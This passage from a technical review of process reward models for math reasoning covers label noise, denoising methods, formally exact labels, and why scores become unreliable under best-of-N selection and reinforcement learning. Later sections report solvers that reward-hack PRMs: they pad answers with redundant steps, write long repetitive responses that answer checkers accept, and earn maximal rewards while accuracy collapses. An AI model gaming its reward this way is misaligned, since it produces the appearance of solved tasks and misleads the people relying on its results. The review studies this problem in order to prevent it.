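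When judge labels replaced the team's Monte Carlo labels, the share of sound Omni-MATH solutions that the reward model passed rose by 41 percentage points, and the share of first errors it located rose by 10. The smaller gain matters much more for F1, which would have risen from 19.8 to about 31.6 if only the share of errors located had changed, compared with about 21.5 if only the share of sound solutions passed had changed.

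The judge labels removed most of the false alarms on hard problems but left most of the missed errors. Such false alarms are expected if the completer often fails after correct steps on hard problems. Some of the change may be leniency, though, since on GSM8K the judge-labelled PRM also passed more sound solutions and located fewer errors.

### Consensus filtering

Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions on which the Monte Carlo and judge labels agreed about the first error, which were about 40% of the total. A PRM trained on these solutions did much better on *ProcessBench* than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge labels.

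Filtering can't catch a mistake that both methods make. It also changes which problems the PRM sees, and may discard many of the hard examples it needs, because the two methods presumably agree more often on easy problems. The review *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) makes the related point that learned verification in general can enrich a training target without changing where the target comes from.

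The Qwen team used consensus filtering for the PRMs it released. The 7-billion-parameter model's F1 falls from 82.4 on GSM8K to 66.3 on Omni-MATH, and the 72-billion-parameter model's falls from 87.3 to 71.1. The larger model does better on every set, but both lose about 16 points, or roughly a fifth of their score, which is a much smaller fall than any in the first table. On *Hard2Verify*, the larger model drops much further, to 37.3.

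Leftover Monte Carlo noise probably isn't the main reason for the remaining 16-point decline. One sign of such noise would be that the models have more trouble locating errors in solutions that reach the right answer. On Omni-MATH they didn't. The smaller model located the first error in 56.0% of those solutions, against 55.2% of all flawed ones, and the larger model in 64.5% against 64.8%. On OlympiadBench they did do worse on flawed solutions with right answers, by 7 and 5 points, so some of this noise may remain.

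### Repairing Monte Carlo labels

Other teams have tried to clean up Monte Carlo labels instead of checking them against a large judge. Xie and colleagues trained three 7-billion-parameter PRMs on the same 128,000 solutions. One used ordinary Monte Carlo labels. Another used the team's corrected labels, which ignore successes that came from self-correction. The third PRM started from these corrected labels and then went through what the team calls noise-aware training:

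1. Train a PRM on the current labels and have it score every training step.
2. Wherever the score differs from the label by more than a threshold, replace the label with the score.
3. Train again on the revised labels, and repeat with a lower threshold.

The thresholds were 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.3, a step labelled 1 that the PRM scores at 0.6 gets a new label of 0.6, while one scored at 0.8 keeps its label of 1.

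| Training | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo labels | 48.7 | 32.5 | 20.6 | 19.9 | 30.4 | 59% |
| Corrected labels | 67.6 | 52.1 | 28.8 | 28.5 | 44.3 | 58% |
| Corrected labels, noise-aware training | 77.9 | 64.6 | 44.1 | 42.8 | 57.4 | 45% |

(The F1 scores for corrected labels are two to four points lower than the paper's own accuracies imply, but the pattern is the same either way.)

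These are large gains, and the full method more than doubled the score on Omni-MATH. But correcting the labels alone hardly changed the relative fall, because it helped on easy problems about as much as on hard ones. In points, the fall grew from 29 with the original labels to 39 with corrected labels and 35 with the full method.

The reward model also continued to reject many sound solutions to hard problems. On Omni-MATH, it passed 55% of sound solutions with the original labels, 56% with the corrected ones and 62% with the full method. The correction doesn't help with steps that are correct but from which the completer never reached the answer, so the team left those to the later rounds of training.

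Xie and colleagues argue that once the labels are fairly clean, a large disagreement between the PRM and the label more likely means the label is wrong, so they trust the PRM. "Fairly clean" seems generous, since they found that about three in ten labels were still wrong after the correction, but the method still worked, at least on this benchmark.

*SCAN*, the denoising method of Ding and colleagues, changes the training labels as well as filtering the solutions. Because Monte Carlo labels often put the error slightly late, *SCAN* replaces the hard label of steps up to two places before the detected error with

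min(c/s, 1),

where c is the completer's success rate from the step and s is its success rate on the whole problem. If the completer normally solves a problem 80% of the time but succeeds only 20% of the time after a certain step, that step's label is 0.25 instead of 1. Dividing by s also makes labels from strong and weak completers more comparable.

Denoising raised average F1 by 8.3 points, from 52.5 to 60.8, when Ding and colleagues trained on 100,000 examples with and without it, adding supervision from a larger model, QwQ-32B, in both cases. This is a fairer measure of denoising than the paper's headline result, a rise from 19.9 to 59.1. The 19.9 is the score of the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, when simply prompted to act as a critic, so that rise also includes everything the model gained from being turned into a PRM. The paper gives only averages for the comparison with and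 without denoising, so we can't tell from it whether denoising helped more on hard problems.

The score of the PRM that reached 59.1 still fell from 80.9 on GSM8K to 44.2 on Omni-MATH, a 45% drop. That PRM was trained on 197,000 examples from three completers. An earlier version, trained on 101,000 examples from a single 1.5-billion-parameter completer, scored 73.8 on GSM8K and 46.5 on Omni-MATH. Adding data from the other two completers raised the score by 7 points on GSM8K, the easiest set, and lowered it by 2 on Omni-MATH, the hardest.

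Ding and colleagues also looked at 60 errors by type. Their PRM caught 15 of 20 calculation errors, but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual errors. The sample is small, but if Olympiad solutions contain logical or conceptual errors more often than calculation errors, a PRM with these detection rates would decline on them even with cleaner labels.

### Labels that are exact by construction

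Some researchers avoid label noise altogether by choosing problems where a program can check every step. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, used planning puzzles such as stacking blocks, the Tower of Hanoi and delivering packages. A planner that always finds a shortest solution graded about a million moves:

| Move | Label |
|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 0 |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
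| Will have to be undone | 0.5 |
| Legal, but not on any shortest route | 0.75 |
| On a shortest route | 1 |

These labels contain no chance error because no completer or annotator is involved. But they measure progress as well as correctness, since a legal but wasteful move gets less than 1.

A PRM trained only on these puzzles reached an F1 of 91.3 on new puzzles of the same kinds. It scored 84.0 on a kind it had never seen, in which an agent must turn off the lights in a set of rooms whose doors break after one use, but it averaged 18.4 on *ProcessBench*. Exact labels evidently don't make a PRM reliable in another subject. Part of the gap may be because the puzzle steps came from templates, so the PRM had never seen ordinary mathematical prose.

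The puzzles were more useful when Pisano and Navigli mixed them with mathematical data.

| Training data | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd* | 67.4 | 7.6 | 30.4 |
| *Math-Shepherd* and puzzles | 71.7 | 23.2 | 44.0 |
| PRM800K | 70.4 | 53.2 | 60.6 |
| PRM800K and puzzles | 77.3 | 51.6 | 62.9 |
| Released 7B Qwen PRM | 82.4 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Released 7B Qwen PRM, further trained on puzzles | 83.2 | 66.5 | 73.6 |

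The puzzles helped most where the mathematical labels were worst. Adding them to *Math-Shepherd* tripled the Omni-MATH score. Adding them to human labels helped on easy problems but slightly hurt on the hardest, so the decline got steeper. They made almost no difference to the Qwen PRM. The mixed datasets were about twice as large as the mathematical ones alone, and no version added the same puzzles with noisy labels, so the gains can't be attributed to the puzzles' exact labels.

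Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, build solutions whose first error is known because they insert it themselves. They start with a chain of logical deductions that a symbolic prover has verified, and corrupt one step, for instance by applying a rule backwards. For most kinds of error, the prover then confirms that the corrupted conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps. It also recalculates the later steps as if the false conclusion were true, so that they are consistent with it. They then translate the chain into ordinary language. The label marking the first error stays exact only if the translation preserves that error and adds no new one.

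Training on this data raised Llama-3.1-8B's average F1 on *ProcessBench* from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and to 19.2 with 20,000. The trained model's F1 was only about 25% lower on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K (16.0 versus 21.2), but that means little when both scores are so low. Chi and Wang call the transfer weak. The result is also a poor test of label quality, because the model was trained on logic and tested on mathematics.

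Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, stayed closer to mathematics. Their method, FoVer, has language models write step-by-step solutions in a formal language, then checks each step with Z3, an automated logic solver, or Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean. Z3 tests whether a step's premises can all be true while its conclusion is false. If they can't, the step is valid. Suppose a step concludes C from B and "A implies B". Both premises can be true while C is false, so Z3 marks the step wrong, even if C follows from something else in the problem.

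The dataset has 40,000 steps, half from logic problems and half from checking answers to grade-school word problems. Kamoi and colleagues tested their PRMs on ordinary-language solutions from *ProcessBench*, using AUROC instead of first-error F1. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Scorer | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
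|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 70.0 | 67.4 | 68.3 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with FoVer | 81.2 | 76.4 | 75.5 | 76.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no extra training | 75.5 | 78.2 | 76.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with FoVer | 86.6 | 88.0 | 84.0 | 84.5 |

The Qwen model loses only 2 points between the easiest set and the hardest, both with and without FoVer, so FoVer's exact labels can't be the reason the decline is so small. The small decline is probably due in large part to the use of AUROC, which needs no threshold and doesn't require the scorer to pass every step before the first error. Longer solutions and shifting scores therefore lower it less.

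FoVer does show that training on exact labels for easy problems can improve scores on Olympiad-level problems about as much as on easy ones. The Qwen model gained 11 points on both GSM8K and Omni-MATH. A strict version of the view that blames unfamiliar material would predict less transfer. But as with the planning puzzles, Kamoi and colleagues didn't train on the same solutions with noisy labels, so some or all of the gain may come just from practice at judging steps.

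Formal labels can also be too strict for ordinary mathematics. In one solution, the solver rounded 245/45 = 5.444… to 5.44 while looking for a whole number between two bounds, and the rounding made no difference. Llama scored the step at 1.00 without extra training, but at 0.68 with FoVer training.

### Why label error and approximation error are not separate causes

The earlier identity splits the total error into approximation error and label error, but we can't use it to say that labels cause, for example, 60% of the decline and the learned scorer causes the rest. The labels also determine what the network learns, so changing them changes both terms.

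In the earlier example, the PRM scores a wrong step (c = 0) at 0.8 and the completer recovers from it 70% of the time, so label error makes up 0.7 of the total error of 0.8. If the developers retrain with exact labels, the label error becomes 0, but the new score depends on how well the network has learned to recognise such steps. The score might drop to 0.1 if the material is familiar, but only to 0.5 if it is unfamiliar. Better labels would then remove 0.7 of the error in the first case and 0.3 in the second, although the original split was the same.

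Bad labels can also cause scoring errors that the identity counts as approximation error. If a completer often fails on problems that look hard, a network trained on its labels may learn to give low scores to anything that looks hard. The network may then give a low score to a sound step in a problem that looks hard but that this completer could easily solve. The Monte Carlo label for that step would be close to 1, and the identity counts the entire gap between the label and the score as approximation error, even though the training labels caused it.

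Labels can affect a step's score indirectly, as in one solution that Xie and colleagues examined. The solver correctly converts the base-3 number 212 to 23. The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels scored this step at 0.40, and the one trained on corrected labels scored it at 0.91. The correction can only lower labels, so the score must have risen either because changed labels on other steps altered what the network learned or because of chance differences in training.

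The judge-labelled PRM from the Qwen comparison raises a similar problem. Its judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, also does worse on harder problems when it checks *ProcessBench* solutions itself, and the PRM scored 12 to 16 points lower than the judge on each of the four sets. The two therefore decline by similar amounts, but the judge's mistakes on these solutions can't have caused the PRM's, because the PRM was never given the judge's verdicts on them. The same problems may be hard for both models.

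A PRM can outperform the model that labelled its data. The released 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM averaged 73.5 on *ProcessBench*, against 61.2 for the judge that helped filter its labels. Requiring the judge's labels to match the Monte Carlo estimates removed many of the judge's mistakes, and the PRM may have averaged out some of the others.

The training method matters too. Pisano and Navigli trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K to predict the annotators' three grades (good, neutral and bad) as numbers. The PRM in the Qwen comparison had learned to sort steps into two classes, with neutral steps counted as good. On Omni-MATH, the new PRM located 50% of first errors, up from 30%, but passed 57% of sound solutions, down from 86%. F1 rose from 44.3 to 53.2, and its relative fall from GSM8K shrank from 35% to 24%. A stricter threshold might have had much the same effect. With a Llama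 model, the same change in training increased the relative fall from 28% to 37%.

The relative fall can therefore differ by ten points or so without any new annotation. The 41% fall with judge labels and the 35% fall with human labels are too close to show that human labels transfer better. The gap between 73% and 41% in the controlled comparison is harder to dismiss.

Separating the two causes would take at least four PRMs, trained on easy or hard problems with noisy or accurate labels, with the solver and the number of examples held constant. Suppose their F1 scores on new Olympiad solutions were as follows:

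| Training problems | Noisy labels | Accurate labels |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 30 |
| Hard | 30 | 60 |

Accurate labels would then improve a PRM trained on easy problems by 10 points and one trained on hard problems by 30 points. The improvement would depend on which problems the labels covered, so neither number would be the share of the decline that labels cause.

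## Whether scores stay reliable when solutions are selected or trained to earn them

Benchmarks measure how well a PRM judges typical solutions, but best-of-N keeps only the top-scoring one, which may be a flawed solution that the PRM overrates. Selection therefore shifts the solutions towards ones the PRM overrates, even if the solver stays the same. Training on the scores increases this shift because the solver learns to write such solutions more often.

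### How selection concentrates errors

Suppose a solver writes 100 solutions to a hard problem and only 5 are sound. The PRM gives all 5 a high score, but it also gives equally high scores to 10% of the 95 flawed solutions, or 9.5 on average, and low scores to the rest. About two thirds of the high-scoring solutions (9.5 of 14.5) are then flawed.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* gives the general formula. If p is the share of sound solutions and α is the share of flawed ones that the PRM overrates, the chance that best-of-N picks a sound solution approaches

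p / (p + (1 − p)α)

as N grows. In the example this limit is 34%. That is far better than the 5% chance from picking at random, but drawing more samples can't raise it any further. On an easier problem, where half of the solutions are sound, the same PRM would pick a sound one 91% of the time. Selection can therefore become less reliable on harder problems even if the PRM is as good as before at judging each solution.

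The paper also proves that rejecting sound solutions only slows the approach to a perfect result, but this holds only if the PRM never overrates a flawed one. If the PRM in the example also rejected half the sound solutions, the top group would contain 2.5 sound and 9.5 flawed solutions, and the limit would drop to 21%.

The formula assumes that every solution gets either a high score or a low one. When scores vary more finely, adding candidates can make selection less accurate. Suppose half of all solutions are sound and score 0.9, 1% are flawed but score 0.95, and the rest score low. Best-of-8 picks a sound solution 92% of the time, because eight candidates rarely include one of the overrated solutions. A set of 100 usually does include one, so best-of-100 picks a sound solution only 37% of the time.

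### Searching with more candidates

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) found that step-by-step search loses its advantage in a similar way over repeated sampling, in which the solver writes complete solutions without guidance. The solvers were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, tested on GSM8K and MATH. To get b finished solutions from a search, the solver wrote 8b candidates at each step and a scorer kept the b it scored highest. The scorer was either a PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels or a value model trained on final answers.

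The measure was coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution. On GSM8K, PRM-guided search was more than 20 points ahead when each method produced one solution. By the time each produced 16, it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points.

The next table shows how many points search leads or trails by in coverage on MATH, with DeepSeekMath as the solver. For each of the last two rows, the training data excluded the difficulty level named in the row.

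| MATH problems | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +8.5 | −11.6 | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 2 | +18.9 | −24.4 | +23.0 | −6.0 |
| Level 3 | +12.1 | −42.5 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 4 | +13.5 | −43.8 | +17.7 | −19.3 |
| Level 5 | +2.5 | −37.8 | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 4, not in training data | +8.1 | −46.1 | +14.1 | −25.8 |
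| Level 5, not in training data | +5.0 | −39.1 | +1.2 | −32.8 |

The deficit generally grows with difficulty, although the PRM's shrinks a little at level 5. Unfamiliarity made a clear difference for the value model but added only one or two points to the PRM's deficit. The solvers hadn't trained on the missing level either, so these rows don't isolate the effect of the scorer's unfamiliarity.

Yu and colleagues examined failed searches guided by the value model. In 77% to 89% of them, the solver had generated at least one promising candidate, meaning one that could still lead to the right answer, but the value model had dropped all the promising ones. This happened most often when there were few of them. A candidate counted as promising if any of several continuations succeeded, the same rule used for hard Monte Carlo labels, so some of the dropped candidates may have contained errors.

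Choosing candidates more randomly helped. In one version, the best-scoring candidate was only about 10% more likely to be kept than the worst. Compared with keeping the top scorers, this raised the share of selections that kept a promising candidate by 6 percentage points on MATH and by 11 on the levels missing from training. Perhaps the top-scoring candidates were similar, so one misjudgement eliminated every alternative.

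These results probably overstate the case for abandoning search. Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions is right, even if nobody can tell which one. That is fair when an exact checker makes the final choice, as in formal proof, but when a PRM chooses, repeated sampling also depends on the PRM picking the right solution. Yu and colleagues also suspect that noisy and missing labels in the *Math-Shepherd* data weakened their PRM, and they didn't test larger scorers or more training data.

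### Scores that change when correctness doesn't

A PRM is easier to mislead if its scores depend on features unrelated to correctness. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by altering solutions in three ways that didn't change whether they were right: adding redundant steps, reordering steps that didn't depend on each other, and adding expressions of confidence. The test used 4,687 solutions to problems from MATH, GSM8K and a third benchmark, after a language model had first inserted an error into about half of the original set.

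The table shows the correlation between each scorer's ratings and correctness (1 is perfect, 0 is none) and how much it dropped after two of the changes.

| Scorer | Original correlation | Drop with redundant steps | Drop with reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 |
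| RLHFlow-PRM-8B | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 |
| Llama-3-8B as critic | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

Confident wording lowered the correlation by at most 0.02. RLHFlow's PRM looks stable mainly because its scores were only weakly related to correctness to begin with. The small critic model was less accurate than four of the PRMs on the original solutions, but the changes barely affected it.

Adding redundant steps raised the Qwen PRM's score by more than a tenth for 48% of the solutions. Part of this increase comes from averaging the step scores. If four steps average 0.7 and two restatements score 0.9 each, the average rises to 0.77. Adding steps can't raise the minimum or the product unless the original steps also get higher scores.

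Some score changes may have been justified. Human reviewers checked 500 altered solutions and judged that about 11% of the reordered ones no longer made sense. The team removed the invalid cases it found, but others probably remain among the unreviewed solutions.

Shihab and colleagues also tried simple defences. Flagging unusually high scores caught almost none of the altered solutions, because they still scored within the normal range. Taking the lower of the PRM's score and a critic's worked best overall, but still missed many cases. The researchers fixed the changes in advance, so the study doesn't show how far a solver in training would learn to make them.

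### Training a solver on the scores

Reinforcement learning on PRM scores usually includes a penalty for moving the solver too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, the trained solver writes a step with probability proportional to

π₀(step) · e^(r/β),

where π₀ is the starting solver's probability, r is the PRM's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Because the score is in the exponent, small errors can have large effects. With β = 0.1, a step that the PRM overrates by 0.3 becomes e³, or about 20, times as likely relative to the alternatives as it would be with the right score.

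A penalty for moving away from the starting model may not offer much protection. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied reward models that score whole responses, and measured quality with a separate "gold" reward model. At a given distance from the starting model, the penalty raised the score from the reward model used in training but did not measurably raise the gold score.

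Training can fail quickly when PRM scores are the reward. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH problems using three different PRMs, without checking any final answers. Accuracy on 5,000 validation problems started at about 53%. With the two ReasonFlux PRMs, it fell to 2.2% and 0.0% within 30 to 40 training steps. With PURE-PRM-7B, it rose to 55.2% at step 20, then fell to 0.0% by about step 40. At the team's usual setting of 128 problems per step and eight solutions per problem, 40 steps is only about 41,000 solutions.

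*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that solvers trained on PRM scores could earn near-perfect rewards while solving fewer than 4% of competition problems.

Any reward that a solver can raise without solving more problems can fail like this, not just a PRM's. When Ye and colleagues rewarded the same solver for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, its reward rose during training while its accuracy on the training problems fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

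Training on step-level rewards doesn't always lead to collapse. In *Math-Shepherd*, rewards from a process reward model improved Mistral-7B, and progress rewards helped when Setlur and colleagues combined them with rewards for final answers.

### Judging a PRM by the solver it trains

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* attributes overrating by PRMs partly to imbalanced training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions are, because a flawed solution usually contains many correct steps before its first error. A PRM that learns to label each step separately may therefore be biased towards labelling steps as correct.

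On PRMBench, a benchmark of errors in individual steps, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps as correct. The paper's training method, PRISM, trains that PRM further on pairs of steps, one correct and one wrong, that continue the same unfinished solution. The penalty for a pair is −log σ(r₊ − r₋), where r₊ and r₋ are the scores of the correct and wrong steps and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty is largest when the wrong step scores higher.

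About 26,000 pairs came from PRM800K's existing labels. Many more came from treating a later step from the same solution as a wrong next step. A later step may be true but skip the reasoning needed to reach it, so these pairs teach the PRM to judge whether a step belongs at that point as well as whether it is correct.

After PRISM, the PRM passed a smaller share of wrong steps (47.1%) but rejected a larger share of correct ones (12.7%, up from 4.3%). If half of the candidate steps in a search were wrong and these rates carried over, 65% of the steps passed after PRISM would be correct, compared with 58% for the original PRM.

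The team then used both versions to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen solver:

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH | AMC | Minerva | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen PRM | 31.2% | 14.2% | 3.6% | 6.3% | 5.0% |
| PRM after PRISM | 42.5% | 15.8% | 9.6% | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The solver trained with PRISM did much better than the other solver on GSM8K, about the same on MATH, and slightly worse on OlympiadBench and Minerva, a set of technical problems. Neither solver got any AIME problems right. The comparison leaves out the solver's accuracy before training, so PRISM may have improved the solver or only reduced the damage from training. Reducing false approvals seems worthwhile, but the evidence that it helps on hard problems is weak.

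### Whether better labels prevent collapse

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained PURE-PRM-7B, one of the three PRMs in the collapsed runs, on human labels from PRM800K and first tested it in best-of-N selection. Given 1,024 solutions per problem from a DeepSeek model, it chose a right answer for 62.6% of MATH problems, compared with 57.4% for majority voting and 42.4% for a single attempt. The same PRM can therefore be useful for selection and fail as the only reward in training.

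Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) tested the labels more closely in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. They trained two PRMs with the same architecture on the same PRM800K solutions, but used the human labels for only one. For the other, they had a general language model judge several solutions together and measured how plausible it rated each possible position of the first error. They then trained this PRM to favour the most plausible positions.

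When the two PRMs were used as rewards, solvers quickly learned to exploit the one trained on human labels. Training with the unsupervised PRM also failed at times, but less often and less severely. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the solver, rewards from the unsupervised PRM led to 4% higher accuracy than rewarding final answers. If label errors caused the failures, one would expect the PRM trained on human labels to have held up better.

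Gadetsky and colleagues also trained the two PRMs by different methods, so we can't tell from their results why the unsupervised one was more robust. That PRM's training included a term that discourages premature certainty, which may have made its scores harder to exploit.

The survey by Liu and colleagues suggests that PRMs suffer from reward hacking because their scores are noisy, perhaps from a lack of step-level annotation. More annotation might help by covering more of the steps that a solver produces during training. But accuracy on a fixed set of solutions only partly predicts how well a reward will work. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, and contrasts this with reinforcement learning, where accuracy plays a different role.

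Approximation error is the more likely explanation for most of these collapses, because training moves the solver towards steps that the PRM's data didn't cover. But part of the problem may be that the labels measure only whether each step is correct. Even a PRM that judged correctness perfectly would approve a response that makes only true statements but never answers the question, so labelling steps more accurately would not fix this.

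### Changing how the solver gets credit

Cheng and colleagues blame the usual way of turning step scores into rewards. Standard reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones, often giving less weight to distant rewards. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum instead. Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that lowest score, and later steps get 0.

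Suppose four steps have rewards of 0.6, 0.5, −0.4 and 0.3, where a negative reward marks a wrong step:

| Credit rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Minimum (PURE) | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

If a solution's score is the sum of its step rewards, the solver gets the most credit for an opening that led to a mistake, and it can raise its score by adding steps with positive rewards. If the score is the lowest step reward, extra steps can't raise it, and a good opening can't make up for an error.

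Cheng and colleagues tested both rules on three Qwen solvers. Training with the sum collapsed almost immediately. With the minimum, PRM rewards alone took about 30% as many training steps to reach results comparable to those from final-answer rewards. Ye and colleagues later used the same PRM, and their solver fell to 0%. They don't say which credit rule they used, and their solver was different, so their result neither confirms nor refutes the benefit of PURE.

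The minimum rule doesn't remove the problem, because a response can still score well at every step without solving anything. Cheng and colleagues describe several forms of reward hacking that they had to correct separately.

### Adding final-answer rewards and limiting scores

The best solver in these experiments was trained by combining PURE with final-answer rewards on 10% of the problems. Built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it averaged 53.3% on five benchmarks. Checking a small share of final answers can therefore help considerably. However, some training runs collapsed within five updates after the answer checker accepted long, repetitive responses as correct.

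Adding an outcome reward doesn't guarantee stability if the process reward keeps its full weight. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports this problem in a model that edits video by calling software tools. Its process reward, assigned by a judge, kept rising, but its outcome reward declined after update 30. The model kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a final result. Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 mitigated the problem. The process reward apparently helped early in training and hurt later. Video editing is very different from mathematics, so the best schedule for a solver that writes proofs could be quite different.

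Limiting the range of step scores does not by itself keep them reliable. If each step can earn at most 1, a ten-step solution can still earn 10 under the sum rule, and a longer one can earn more. The minimum rule keeps the total within the range of a single score, but a flawed solution can still reach the top of that range. In *ScalePRM*, solvers trained with generative PRMs and no constraints on response format reached the maximum reward of 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while their accuracy on MATH and AIME dropped to near zero. A learned outcome reward model also collapsed, but not until about step 400.

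Developers can also keep updating the PRM on the solver's new solutions, as PRIME and DeepSeekMath-V2 do. This addresses the shift directly, but it works only as well as the source of the new labels.
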